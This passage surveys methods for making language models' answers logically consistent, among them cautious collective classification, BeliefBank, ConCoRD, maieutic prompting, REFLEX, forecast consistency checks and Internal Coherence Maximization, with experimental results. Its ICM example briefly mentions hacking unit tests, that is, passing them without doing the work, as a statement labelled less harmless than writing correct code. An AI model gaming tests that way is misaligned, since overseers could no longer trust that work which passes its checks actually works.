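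A cautious version of iterative classification differs only slightly from the ordinary one. It first uses only the labels that are already known. In the next round it also uses the most confident 10% of its guesses, then the most confident 20%, and so on until it uses them all. It treats the remaining labels as missing, and can still revise a label it used in an earlier round. Gibbs sampling is also cautious, because a doubtful label keeps changing from round to round and so has less influence on its neighbours. Belief propagation is cautious because it passes on probabilities instead of definite labels.

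To isolate the effect of caution, McDowell and colleagues also built versions of Gibbs sampling and belief propagation that always treat the most likely label as if it were certain. They compared all six methods on artificial graphs of 250 items with five possible labels. No labels were known in the test graphs. The table gives the percentage of items each method labelled correctly, averaged over 25 trials:

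| Method | Standard graphs | Weak attributes | Many links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative classification, cautious | 78.9 | 58.2 | 80.6 |
| Iterative classification, ordinary | 72.3 | 47.7 | 77.0 |
| Gibbs sampling, cautious | 81.8 | 60.6 | 80.8 |
| Gibbs sampling, not cautious | 71.8 | 46.7 | 76.4 |
| Belief propagation, cautious | 77.8 | 55.7 | 69.7 |
| Belief propagation, not cautious | 73.9 | 45.5 | 54.3 |

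On the standard graphs, caution added 3.9 to 10.0 percentage points, while the three cautious methods were within 4 points of each other. McDowell and colleagues conclude that the degree of caution usually matters more than the choice of algorithm. The exception is graphs with many links, where even cautious belief propagation did worse than ordinary iterative classification.

Caution helped most when wrong guesses were likely and influential. With 10% of the labels known, it added 6 to 7 points on the standard graphs but 20 points when the attributes were very weak. Caution can prevent little when links are poor evidence about labels, and its advantage grew as linked items became more likely to share a label, from 4 or 5 points at a moderate level to between 9 and 12 at a high one.

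Caution matters less when many labels are known. With half the labels known, the cautious methods had only a small advantage. McDowell and colleagues think this explains why an earlier comparison found no consistent difference between Gibbs sampling and iterative classification. The way that comparison chose test items had in effect left at least half of the labels known.

They also tested real data, including research papers, university web pages and records of terrorist incidents. Caution helped most on the two collections of papers in which linked items agreed most often, and not at all on the terrorist incidents, where the links carried little information. Cautious iterative classification was the only method that did better on average than the ordinary version on every real dataset. It also takes much less computation than Gibbs sampling, because it needs 10 rounds rather than the typical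 thousands.

The number of links had a less regular effect. On the four real datasets with informative links, cautious iterative classification gained an average of 8.3 points on items with one or two links, 10.3 on items with six to ten, and only 0.2 on items with 11 to 20. McDowell and colleagues suggest that an item with few links is less exposed to its neighbours' errors, while the correct neighbours of an item with many links can outweigh an occasional mistake. They treat this explanation as tentative for the real data because they could not vary the number of links directly.

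A program can also be too cautious. Versions that stopped after using 70% or 30% of the guesses were less accurate than the version that eventually used them all. Ignoring the links gave the lowest accuracy, well below even ordinary iterative classification. This suggests starting a joint inference with the most reliable judgments and gradually adding the rest instead of discarding them.

### Cautious learning

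The same researchers proposed a method they call cautious learning to correct the mismatch between training and use. They set aside part of the labelled data and hide as many of its labels as will be unknown in practice. They then run the whole inference with several settings for the strength of the links and keep the setting that gives the most accurate labels.

Cautious learning sometimes raised accuracy greatly, as on artificial graphs with many links, where belief propagation went from 21.5% to 69.7%. In another test on graphs with many links, a standard setting for Gibbs sampling gave 99% of the best achievable accuracy when 80% of the labels were known, but only 61% of it when none were. A setting that looks nearly perfect in a test where most labels are known can therefore fail badly on new questions.

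On the real data, cautious learning added between 0.7 and 5.6 points when there were few attributes, but only some of these gains were statistically significant. McDowell and colleagues suggest that the data they set aside sometimes differed too much from the test data.

The chemist from the first section could adapt this procedure to choose constraint weights. They would ask the model about well-studied compounds, hide the known answers from the program, run joint inference on the model's answers with several sets of weights, and choose the set that gave the most correct answers. Tuning the weights on a graph already filled with correct answers would make the constraints look more useful than they are.

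### When the wrong answer is the confident one

Starting with the most confident guesses does not help if one of them is wrong. In the whale example with "fish" at 0.90, a program that works in order of confidence would accept "fish" first and then check the other guesses against it.

In *Meta-Prediction for Collective Classification* (2010), McDowell, Gupta and Aha train a second classifier to estimate whether each guess is correct. It uses the first classifier's confidence and other signs, such as whether the item's own attributes support the label, whether its neighbours agree with each other, how many known labels are nearby, and whether the program is assigning that label suspiciously often. The program then starts with the guesses the second classifier rates most reliable.

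They tested this on documents with only ten words each as attributes and 10% of the labels known. On the university web pages, the error rate was 60.3% for ordinary iterative classification, 32.5% for the cautious version and 24.5% with the second classifier. On Cora, a collection of machine learning papers, the three rates were 51.5%, 36.2% and 31.3%. With 100 words instead of ten, the second classifier lowered the error rate by at most one percentage point, which was not significant.

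Some of these signs are available for a language model's answers, such as whether the model's answer to a direct question matches the one joint inference assigns. But learning how much each sign matters requires questions with known answers.

### When a whole region takes the wrong label

Sometimes an error spreads until a whole group of linked items has the wrong label. Bilgic and Getoor (2009) call this flooding in *Reflect and Correct*. They describe how a group of positive items surrounded by negative ones can end up wrongly labeled negative.

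Flooding can happen even when the search is exact. Suppose a model correctly answers "true" to four related questions, each with a confidence of 0.7, and six soft constraints of weight 1 penalize mismatches between these answers and others that are correctly "false". Keeping the four answers breaks all six constraints, for a total penalty of 6. Reversing them carries a penalty of only 3.39, so an exact solver makes all four wrong. The constraints cause this error because they penalize differences between answers that should differ.

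Bilgic and Getoor measured flooding by comparing a program's accuracy when it was given the true labels of each item's neighbours with its accuracy when it had to use its own guesses. On Cora, the difference was 11 percentage points for iterative classification and 43 for belief propagation on a Markov random field, a model that scores all the labels together. On CiteSeer, another collection of papers, the differences were 6 and 35 points. These tests were demanding because Bilgic and Getoor trained on one third of the papers and removed all links between those papers and the rest.

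In artificial graphs of 2,000 items, flooding grew as the items' own attributes became noisier. When attributes were noisy, flooding also grew as linked items became more likely to share a label. This made little difference when attributes were reliable, because enough items could be labelled correctly despite their neighbours' errors.

Their remedy is to ask an expert for a few labels where the program has probably made a mistake. A classifier estimates the chance of a mistake from three signs:

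- The item's own attributes disagree with the label that joint inference gave it.
- The same is true of its neighbours.
- The label is more common in the results than in the training data. For instance, a program may give a label to 60% of the items when only 20% should have it.

The program then requests the label of a suspect item with many suspect neighbours, repeats the inference with that label fixed, and looks for the next suspect item. This method was significantly more accurate than the alternatives in most of the tests and never significantly less accurate.

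One alternative was to request labels for the items with the most links, on the assumption that these would influence the most neighbours. With iterative classification on CiteSeer, accuracy on the remaining items was lower than with no requests at all. The well-connected items had probably been right already, so the requests used up the budget without correcting anything, and removing these easy items from the score lowered the average. Another alternative was to choose requests by estimating how much each would reduce the expected error. With belief propagation, this did worse than choosing items at random, because nearly all the probabilities were close to 0 or 1 and didn't help locate the mistakes.

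The chemist could look for similar signs. A single reversed answer about a compound may be an ordinary correction, but if joint inference reverses a dozen linked answers in the same direction, the chemist should check one near the middle of the group before accepting the rest.

### When the number or quality of links changes

Constraint weights that work on a small graph can be too strong on a larger one. Suppose each neighbour that supports an answer adds 1 to its log-odds and each that opposes it subtracts 1. With three neighbours in support and two opposed, the answer's probability is 0.73. With 30 in support and 20 opposed, it is 0.99995, although the share in support is still 60%. That near-certainty would be justified if the 50 neighbours were independent, but not if many of them repeat the same mistake.

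Using the share of neighbours in favour, instead of the count, prevents this growth, but it also discards evidence when the neighbours are independent. McDowell and colleagues had their programs select between such measures automatically, and the better choice depended on the classifier and the data.

McDowell and colleagues met a related problem on the university web pages when they added links between pairs of pages that a third page cites. These links seemed very reliable because they joined pages of the same type 90% of the time, yet accuracy became erratic for most of the methods. They suspect that a few pages with very many links produced most of the agreement, and that what the programs learned from those pages didn't hold for pages with few links. A constraint can likewise be accurate on average but less reliable for statements with few connections.

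False links make errors spread faster. *Node Classification in Uncertain Graphs* (Dallachiesa, Aggarwal and Palpanas, 2014) points out that they create shortcuts between distant and largely unrelated parts of a graph. One of the paper's methods starts with only the most probable links and adds less probable ones later, choosing how many to use by testing on items with known labels. This method suits constraints from an entailment classifier, because each already has an estimated probability.

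### When noisy links still allow recovery

Noisy links can still lead to the right answers if each answer has several independent links. Consider constraints that say whether two statements have the same truth value, and suppose each constraint is wrong with probability ε. Along a single chain of d links, the chance of correctly inferring the last statement from the first is

½[1 + (1 − 2ε)ᵈ].

If each link in a chain of true/false answers has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance of correctly inferring the answer at one end from the answer at the other is 90% after one link, 66% after five and 55% after ten. Knowing the answer at one end of a long chain therefore tells us almost nothing about the answer at the other end.

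A grid is much more robust. If a statement has four neighbours whose truth values are known, its value can be decided by a majority of the four links, with ties broken at random. The result is wrong only when at least three links are wrong, or when two are wrong and the tie breaks the wrong way. This happens 2.8% of the time if 10% of the links are wrong, and 0.7% of the time if 5% are, so halving the links' error rate removes about three quarters of the mistakes.

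A compact group is even harder to reverse by accident. A square block of four statements in the grid has eight links to the outside, and at least four would have to be wrong for the block to reverse. With 10% of the links wrong, the chance that they favour reversing the block, again counting half of the ties, is about 0.3%.

These calculations depend on the links failing independently. If a model wrongly classifies whales as fish, it may also write several rules that follow from that error, and those rules would all be wrong together. When links express only agreement and disagreement, reversing every answer leaves every relation unchanged, so determining which set of answers is right requires the model's own judgments or an anchor.

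### How far one change can reach

In 1968, Roland Dobrushin gave a condition under which changing one item in a network has a limited effect. For rules like the two in the whale example, switching one statement between true and false can change a neighbour's probability by at most tanh(w/4), where w is the rule's weight. This limit is 0.46 for a weight of 2 and 0.12 for a weight of 0.5.

Let c be the largest sum of these limits over any one statement's links. If c is less than 1, switching one statement can change the probabilities of all the others by at most c / (1 − c) in total, however large the graph is. With four links of weight 0.5 per statement, c is 0.50 and the total change is at most about 1. With three links of weight 2, c is 1.39, so errors may still stay local but the condition no longer guarantees it. Low weights also limit how much a correct answer can help its neighbours.

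The guarantee covers the exact probabilities but not the best set, which can change abruptly. When the confidence in "fish" rises from 0.84 to 0.85, all three answers in the best set change from right to wrong, while the exact probability that a whale is a fish rises only from 0.45 to 0.47. Even with "fish" at 0.90, this probability is 0.58, and the probability that a whale is a mammal is 0.43, so the wrong answers are still more likely than the right ones but clearly doubtful.

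### Warning signs

A confident answer with many links is worth checking before inference starts. An answer with a confidence of 0.99 outweighs five correct answers with confidences of 0.7, but not six. If it is wrong and strong constraints link it directly to five such answers, inference can make all five wrong too, for six errors in total. If the model is overconfident and the figure should be 0.90, the same answer should outweigh only two. A quick test is to compare an answer's log-odds with the total log-odds of the neighbours that contradict it. If the margin is narrow, a small error in the confidences could decide the result.

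A wrong answer can overturn correct ones more easily when the model is less confident in the correct ones. If the model had given the two correct answers about whales a confidence of 0.6 each instead of 0.7, "fish" would have needed a confidence of only 0.69 to overturn them. If it had given them 0.9 each, "fish" would have needed 0.988.

Dense links give correct answers more chances to override a mistake, but they also create the loops that make belief propagation overconfident, so probabilities near 0 or 1 in a densely linked group are harder to interpret. One can examine such a group by removing one answer at a time and solving again. In the whale example with "fish" at 0.90, removing the model's answer about fish restores both correct answers, while removing either of the other two leaves "fish" in place. An answer whose removal changes many others is the best one to check independently.

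## What explicit constraints have done for language models' accuracy

Between 2021 and 2023, BeliefBank, maieutic prompting, ConCoRD and REFLEX each put a constraint solver on top of a language model. Consistency rose in all three systems whose developers measured it. Accuracy rose by as much as 25 percentage points in some tests and hardly changed in others. Newer models have since surpassed all the ones tested, so the results are dated, but they help show where the gains came from.

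| System | Model | Questions | Source of constraints | Accuracy (%) | Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeliefBank (2021) | Macaw, large | Facts about animals and plants | People | F1 69.3 → 85.8 | 72.5 → 96.0 |
| Maieutic prompting (2022) | GPT-3 | Com2Sense | The model and an entailment classifier | 58.1 → 72.5 | Not measured |
| Maieutic prompting | GPT-3 | CSQA 2.0 | The same | 54.1 → 69.5 | Not measured |
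| Maieutic prompting | GPT-3 | CREAK | The same | 60.3 → 85.2 | Not measured |
| ConCoRD (2022) | Macaw, large | BeliefBank's facts | An entailment classifier | F1 83.1 → 91.4 | 83.5 → 92.0 |
| ConCoRD | Macaw, 3B | BeliefBank's facts | The same | F1 85.5 → 93.1 | 87.1 → 94.7 |
| ConCoRD | LXMERT | Questions about pictures | The same | 65.6 → 70.6 | Not measured |
| ConCoRD | ViLT | Questions about pictures | The same | 78.4 → 80.4 | Not measured |
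| REFLEX (2023) | Entailer, 11B | EntailmentBank | The model | 79.4 → 79.9 | 87.0 → 96.1 |
| REFLEX | Entailer, 11B | OBQA | The model | 74.0 → 75.0 | 88.2 → 95.9 |
| REFLEX | Entailer, 11B | QuaRTz | The model | 80.2 → 80.0 | 85.7 → 96.6 |

Com2Sense, CSQA 2.0 and CREAK consist of true-or-false statements that test common sense and factual knowledge. REFLEX's three question sets are multiple-choice. ConCoRD, maieutic prompting and REFLEX all used the solver RC2.

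BeliefBank and REFLEX measured consistency against the same rules that their solvers were designed to satisfy, so a high score mainly confirms that the solver worked. ConCoRD measured it against BeliefBank's handwritten rules, which its solver had not used, so its rise from 83.5% to 92.0% is better evidence that the answers became more consistent in general.

### BeliefBank

Macaw mostly erred by accepting false statements, which constraints can easily correct. Kassner and colleagues found that it answered "yes" to about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true. For example, it accepted that a poodle is a bathroom. Rules about which categories exclude each other catch many such errors. A stricter cut-off for accepting a "yes" might also have caught some of them, but the experiment did not test one.

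The solver helped much more as the model answered more related questions. The questions came in ten batches, and after each batch the solver reconsidered all the answers so far. The F1 of the raw answers stayed at about 69% throughout. With the solver, F1 was 72.3% after the first batch and 85.8% after the last, so the gain grew from about 3 points to 16.5. The model and the rules stayed the same, but the rules connected more answers as the batches accumulated.

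Kassner and colleagues also had the model use its earlier answers without a solver or constraints. Adding three randomly chosen earlier answers about the same animal or plant to each new question raised F1 to 77.8%, an improvement about half as large as the solver's. Consistency did not improve. It was 72.3%, compared with 72.5% for the raw answers. Accuracy and consistency can each rise without the other.

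Choosing the earlier answers by their links in the constraint graph gave an F1 of 79.5%. Combining this with the solver gave 86.6%, only 0.8 points more than the solver alone. The order of the questions also mattered. In one test, the model answered every question first and then reconsidered each one while shown the most relevant of its raw answers, and F1 was only 74.5%, probably because those answers had not yet been corrected.

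Labelled data also contributed to these results, because Kassner and colleagues chose the rule weights that gave the highest F1 on 1,072 labelled facts about seven other animals and plants. The answer key came partly from the same rules, so it favours any method that follows them.

### ConCoRD

Mitchell and colleagues tested ConCoRD on nearly the same facts as BeliefBank and with the same size of Macaw, yet the raw answers had an F1 of 83.1%, compared with 69.3% for BeliefBank. A likely reason is the wording of the questions, which followed templates such as "Is it true that a lion is able to drink liquids?" If so, changing the wording raised F1 almost as much as BeliefBank's solver did.

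The handwritten rules had less to correct because the raw answers were better. They raised F1 by 3.1 points in this test, compared with 16.5 points in the original experiment. The comparison is not exact, because the two solvers also weighed confidence differently.

The entailment classifier's constraints raised F1 by 8.3 points. Part of this gain may come from what the classifier learned from its own training data, sentence pairs labelled by people. In that sense, ConCoRD combined two models' knowledge rather than only drawing out Macaw's.

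It is hard to say which kind of constraint was responsible. The large Macaw model reached 89.2% with contradictions alone but only 82.7% with entailments alone, slightly below its raw answers. The 3B model did better with entailments (91.7%) than with contradictions (86.5%).

On questions about pictures, ConCoRD raised accuracy by 5 points for LXMERT and 2 points for the more accurate ViLT. It chose between each model's top two answers. Always picking the correct answer when it was one of the two would have given accuracies of 82.4% and 88.2%, so the constraints achieved about 30% of the possible gain for LXMERT and 20% for ViLT. Mitchell and colleagues also report the share of pictures for which the model answered every question correctly. They call this "perfect consistency", but it is a stricter measure of accuracy. It rose from 36.0% to 40.9% for LXMERT and from 48.9% to 54.8% for ViLT.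 They had set ConCoRD's two adjustable numbers using 123,746 labelled questions about other pictures.

### Maieutic prompting

The table compares maieutic prompting with asking GPT-3 directly, which makes the gains look larger than they would in a fairer comparison. Jung and colleagues also tested majority voting over 20 sampled explanations and answers. Voting scored 61.4% on Com2Sense, 60.8% on CSQA 2.0 and 70.5% on CREAK, and maieutic prompting beat these scores by 11.1, 8.7 and 14.7 points. Having GPT-3 generate 20 pieces of background knowledge before answering worked better than voting on CREAK, scoring 75.4%.

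Maieutic prompting and voting used roughly similar amounts of computation. Maieutic prompting generated at most 18 explanations per question, fewer than the 20 that voting used, but it also required queries to the model about whether each explanation and its denial were true.

Further tests on Com2Sense suggest that most of the 11.1-point lead over voting came from the entailment classifier. When Jung and colleagues replaced it with GPT-3's own estimates of how explanations relate to answers, accuracy fell 6.9 points, from 72.5% to 65.6%. The other 4.2 points came from the explanations and the solver together, and no test removed only the solver.

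The solver also needed enough explanations. When the model explained only the original statement, accuracy was 61.3%, about the same as with voting. Accuracy rose to 72.5% when the model also explained its explanations, but a third layer of explanations didn't raise it further. Jung and colleagues suggest that deeper explanations drift off topic.

The system's settings were chosen using the same development questions, which could have inflated these figures. But accuracy on Com2Sense's separate test questions was 75.0%, so there is no sign of inflation.

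The maieutic prompting experiments included tests on pairs of similar statements with opposite answers, such as "Barack Obama has daughters" and "Barack Obama has no daughter", though they did not measure consistency directly. On CREAK's version of this test, maieutic prompting scored 77.4% and voting scored 64.8%.

### REFLEX

REFLEX is the clearest case of consistency rising with little change in accuracy. Kassner and colleagues found that its extra questions and computation raised consistency by 8 to 11 points. The accuracy of the final answers changed by only +0.5, +1.0 and −0.2 points, or about two questions out of 339, five out of 500 and two out of 784.

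One reason may be that REFLEX's baseline was harder to beat, because the model already chose the single option it was most confident in. In BeliefBank's baseline, the model judged each statement separately as true or false, so it could accept every false category offered.

Another reason is that the solver did not correct some of the model's false beliefs, either because the model was too confident in them or because there was too little evidence against them. This was the case for about 30% of the 50 wrong answers that Kassner and colleagues examined. For example, the model was confident that a river delta is a kind of water reservoir and that a water reservoir could always provide fresh water. It had correctly rejected the statement that river deltas could always provide fresh water, but the solver changed this answer to "true".

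REFLEX needed less labelled data than ConCoRD did in its picture tests. Its developers tuned nine settings on one set of EntailmentBank questions and used the same values for all three tests. They present the unchanged accuracy as a success because a user can see which of the model's other answers support its choice. That may be useful, but an answer with consistent support was no more likely to be right.

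### Checking claims against retrieved texts

More recent work has used constraint graphs to check a model's claims against outside texts. *FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) splits a long answer into separate claims and retrieves texts about each one. A language model then judges whether each text supports or contradicts a claim. The program starts with a probability of 0.5 for every claim and 0.99 for every text, and calculates the probability of each claim given all these judgments.

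In one example, a text supports a claim with probability 0.8 and another contradicts it with probability 0.9, which gives the claim a probability of 0.32. When a third text contradicts the second, the claim's probability rises to 0.59, although the third text has no direct link to the claim.

They tested three versions of the graph on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, in which people had labelled each claim as supported or not. The F1 figures below are for Llama-3.1-70B, and the last column is calculated from an average of 31 claims per biography and three Wikipedia texts per claim:

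| Links in the graph | F1 | Comparisons per biography, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Each claim with the texts retrieved for it | 0.71 | 93 |
| Each claim with all the texts | 0.83 | 2,883 |
| Each claim with all the texts, and the texts with each other | 0.83 | 11,439 |

The best rival methods, which only prompted the model to judge each claim against its texts, scored 0.73. The graph therefore did no better than these methods when it used only each claim's own texts. It did better when the program compared every claim with every text, because a text retrieved for one claim is often relevant to another. Links between the texts made no difference because, according to Marinescu and colleagues, most of them only recorded that two texts were equivalent.

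The extra links also worsened results when the relations were judged poorly. With an older, smaller model classifying the relations, F1 fell from 0.66 when each claim was linked only to its own texts to 0.53 when each claim was linked to all the texts.

These results come from a checker with access to Wikipedia, so they are not evidence that constraints draw out what a model already knows. Questions from an online history forum had no answer key, and on these FactReasoner accepted about as many claims as the other methods. *FactCorrector* (2026) uses this kind of graph to correct long answers.

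### Training a model to obey constraints

A solver corrects a model's answers after the model has given them, while training can make the model less likely to give conflicting answers at all. *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) describes LoCo-LM, which trains a model on labelled facts, such as "a poodle is a dog", while penalizing answers that break BeliefBank's rules. The model is then tested on what follows from those facts.

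Trained on these starting facts alone, LoCo-LM was more accurate and more consistent than ConCoRD. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the constraints, because ConCoRD did not train the model on any labelled facts. Ordinary training on the same facts is a better comparison. LoCo-LM did better than ordinary training when labelled facts were scarce, but was only competitive with it on larger training sets. The test also used BeliefBank's answer key, so training a model to follow the rules partly trained it to reproduce the key.

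*Revealed Rationality* (2026) reviews several methods for training models to give coherent probabilities and concludes that training can improve coherence. In one of these methods, a model learned Bayesian reasoning from another model's worked examples and also improved on new tasks. The examples may have taught the model a skill it lacked, so this gain too could come from something other than the constraints.

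### Forecasts scored against outcomes

Forecasting is a cleaner test because the model cannot have memorized the outcome of an event that happens after its training data ends, and that outcome does not depend on anyone's rules. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25.

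Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure a forecaster's inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against its forecasts. If a forecaster gives a 60% chance to each of two candidates who cannot both win, a trader can bet against both at those odds and make money whatever happens.

They turned this measure into a method for correcting forecasts:

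1. Write questions that are logically related to the original one.
2. Ask the model for a probability for each.
3. Replace the probabilities with the consistent set that would give the trader the largest guaranteed profit against the old ones.
4. Keep the new probability for the original question.

They applied this to forecasts by GPT-4o-mini on questions drawn from news articles in 2024. Each row in the table shows the result of enforcing a rule four times over. "Expected evidence" is the rule that the probability of A must equal its average probability with and without B, weighted by how likely B is. The third column gives the trader's average guaranteed profit across ten kinds of rule:

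| Rule enforced | Cases that break it | Average violation of all ten rules | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 43% → 9% | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 27% → 3% | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 43% → 6% and 27% → 2% | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 27% → 20% | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Enforcing negation made the forecasts much more consistent on negation but less accurate. It also made them less consistent on other rules; for example, the share of cases that broke the rule for "A and B" rose from 20% to 65%.

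The other two rules improved accuracy slightly, but the constraints may not be the reason. Enforcing the paraphrase rule four times amounts to averaging the forecasts for five wordings of a question, and averaging several forecasts often helps by itself. The expected-evidence rule brings in forecasts about other events, and Paleka and colleagues suggest comparing it with asking the model to consider those events before it answers. They conclude that the method did not reliably improve accuracy.

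It can also be expensive. Using all ten rules once takes 49 model calls per question, at an estimated cost of about 2 cents with GPT-4o-mini. Using them four times over would take 49⁴ calls, or nearly six million, and cost about $2,500 per question.

Their comparison of different forecasters looks more encouraging. The more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.85 depending on the questions and the measure of inconsistency. Part of the reason is that more capable models are better at both. Choosing the more consistent of two models may therefore be sensible, even though making one model more consistent does not improve its accuracy.

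### Why a correction can make the original question worse

The harm from negation is consistent with the theorem that projection always lowers total squared error, because the theorem covers all the linked questions together and Paleka and colleagues scored only the original ones. They also used a different correction, based on a logarithmic score, but the same problem arises with squared error.

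Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.8 to an event that will happen and 0.6 to the event not happening. Projection changes these to 0.6 and 0.4. The total squared error falls from 0.40 to 0.32, as the theorem guarantees. But the error on the first question rises from 0.04 to 0.16, because projection moves its forecast toward the 0.4 implied by the worse forecast. If forecasts for negated questions are generally worse, making each pair sum to 1 will tend to worsen the forecasts for the original questions.

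*Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) proves that this limit is general, since no correction made without knowing the outcomes can guarantee a better score on any single question. *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025) proves that projection improves a model's probabilities on average, assuming the correct probabilities satisfy the constraints or nearly do.

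Related questions should be ones the model answers at least as well as the original. If a chemist wants to know whether a compound blocks an enzyme, making that answer consistent with a set of less accurate answers does little to help, even if the set as a whole improves.

### The gain on more recent models

Projection has done better in some later tests. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) applied it to probabilities from language-model agents with several components, and the average Brier score fell by 5.5%, from about 0.220 to 0.208. Extra sampling explains little of the improvement, because projecting a single sample gave a score 5.1% lower than combining several samples without projection.

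The most informative recent test is in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), which used 1,587 questions released between May and July 2026. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the opposite question, a set of alternatives of which exactly one had to happen, and a chain of questions in which each event implied the next. GPT-5.1, a November 2025 model with access to a news search, then forecast all of them separately.

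To reconcile the forecasts, they trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on earlier questions whose outcomes were known. It read all of GPT-5.1's related forecasts, along with the evidence and reasoning behind each, and gave a new probability. The table compares this method with others, as changes from GPT-5.1's original forecasts:

| Method | Brier score | Violations among opposites and alternatives | Violations in chains |
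|---|---|---|---|
| Trained reconciler | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Combining ten forecasts for the same question | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Language model without special training | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The two methods that removed every violation were the least accurate of the four, and one of them made the forecasts worse. Projection comes closest to isolating the effect of the constraints, although it also uses the extra forecasts for the related questions. It lowered the Brier score from 0.152 to about 0.147. Combining ten forecasts for the same question, with no constraints, lowered the score by more than twice as much.

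Most of the trained reconciler's gain depended on the reasoning. When Yuan and colleagues removed it and left only the questions and probabilities, the improvement shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%, about the same as for projection. The reasoning may show that one of two conflicting forecasts missed an important news report or misread the question, which can't be seen from the probabilities alone.

The reconciler also learned from known outcomes, so someone without labelled data could not get its gain. But simple recalibration with Platt scaling, a standard way to adjust probabilities, worsened the Brier score by 1.7%. The reconciler therefore seems to have learned something about weighing evidence, beyond correcting general overconfidence.

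Nobody appears to have measured how much a solver would improve a current model's accuracy on ordinary factual questions. REFLEX's developers expected their approach to reduce inconsistency in newer models too, but did not test this. BeliefBank's rules corrected many errors like "a poodle is a bathroom", which newer models probably make less often. A solver could still help correct their remaining errors if the related answers are more reliable, but REFLEX's results give little reason to expect a large gain.

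## Letting the model judge which answers fit together

Most of the systems in the previous section relied on constraints that a person or a model had stated explicitly. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which Wen and colleagues introduced in June 2025 and revised in January 2026, keeps only a few simple constraints. Otherwise, it uses a base model (one trained only to predict text) to estimate how well each answer fits with the others.

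### The score

ICM labels a batch of items, usually "true" or "false", and scores the whole set of labels. The main part of the score is mutual predictability, which measures how well the model can predict each label when shown all the others. The program puts every other item and its label into the prompt, reads off the probability of the remaining label, and does the same for each item in turn. If item i has the text xᵢ and the label yᵢ, the mutual predictability of a labelled set D is

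P(D) = Σ ln p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled items).

The highest possible value is 0, which means that the model predicts every label with certainty. The full score is

U(D) = αP(D) − I(D),

where I(D) counts contradictions between pairs of labels and α sets the balance between the two parts. Wen and colleagues started with α = 50.

They illustrate the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
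2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Unit tests check whether a program works, and hacking them means passing them without doing the job. Statements 1 and 2 can't both be true, nor can statements 3 and 4. Wen and colleagues require exactly one of each pair to be true, which leaves four of the 16 possible sets of labels. A model that understands harmlessness should easily predict "true" for statement 2 from "true" for statement 4, and vice versa.

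The probabilities in this table are invented:

| Labels for statements 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the others | 50 × P(D) | I(D) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.70 | −71.3 | 0 | −71.3 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.30 | −240.8 | 0 | −240.8 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

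The first row is the intended answer. The second reverses every label, so it still follows a pattern, but one less natural to the model. The third follows no clear pattern and scores far lower.

The last row has the best score, although it breaks both constraints. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order. But a run of identical labels is very easy to predict, and at α = 50 each count in I(D) lowers the score only as much as a 2% drop in the probability of a single label. Wen and colleagues found that maximizing the score still left many contradictions in practice, so their search also repairs contradictions directly.

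### The search

Checking every set of labels is impossible for realistic batches, so ICM builds up a set gradually:

1. Give random labels to eight randomly chosen items and repair any contradictions among them.
2. Pick an item, which may already have a label. Unlabelled items that share a constraint with labelled ones get a much higher chance, for example 100 times the usual one.
3. Give the item whichever label the model finds more probable with the other labelled items in the prompt.
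4. Repair contradictions. For each contradictory pair, try all the consistent combinations of labels and choose the one with the highest score.
5. Keep the changes if the score has risen. If it has fallen by d, keep them with probability e^(−d/T), where the "temperature" T starts at 10 and gradually falls.
6. Return to step 2.

The program makes the repair before deciding whether to accept a new label because a correct label may contradict several wrong labels that agree with one another. If the program scored the correct label before the repair, it would probably reject that label.

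The number of starting labels also matters. With none, the model didn't understand the task well and did little better than chance. Labelling every item at the start, whether at random or with the model's unaided answers, often trapped the search in a poor set of labels.

The last steps make the search increasingly selective. Suppose the model gives a new label a probability of 0.9 and the label doesn't change how predictable the others are. Adding it lowers the score by 5.3, because every label with a probability below 1 adds a negative term. The program would accept it 59% of the time at the start but only about 2% of the time after 1,000 rounds. This helps explain why Wen and colleagues sometimes reduced α to 20 or 30 when the search was rejecting too many labels. It also means the program tends to label easy items before hard ones.

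### Results on four tasks

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on four kinds of judgment. GSM8K consists of school maths problems, and the task is to say whether a proposed solution is correct. TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions. Alpaca asks which of two replies is more helpful and harmless, and the blog task from the first section asks which of two posts a man wrote. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.1 base models on new items after learning from labels of different origins:

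| Task | Answer key | One person per item | GPT-4o | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1% | – | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | – | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Alpaca | – | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Blog authorship | 80.5% | – | 77.0% | 79.7% |

ICM's labels were almost as useful as the answer key on the three tasks that had one. Without any examples, the Llama models scored about 48% on GSM8K, 60% on TruthfulQA and 50% on Alpaca. The GPT-4o labels test voting, since each is the majority answer among ten samples. They did worse than ICM's labels on every task, although GPT-4o is a stronger model and people had trained it extensively. ICM also beat contrast-consistent search, which looks for truth in a network's internal activity, by 10 to 28 percentage points on the first three tasks.

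Alpaca's test labels are majority votes among four people, while each human label used for training came from one person. ICM's 2.5-point lead suggests that its labels are less noisy than one person's, but it doesn't show that ICM judges helpfulness better than people do.

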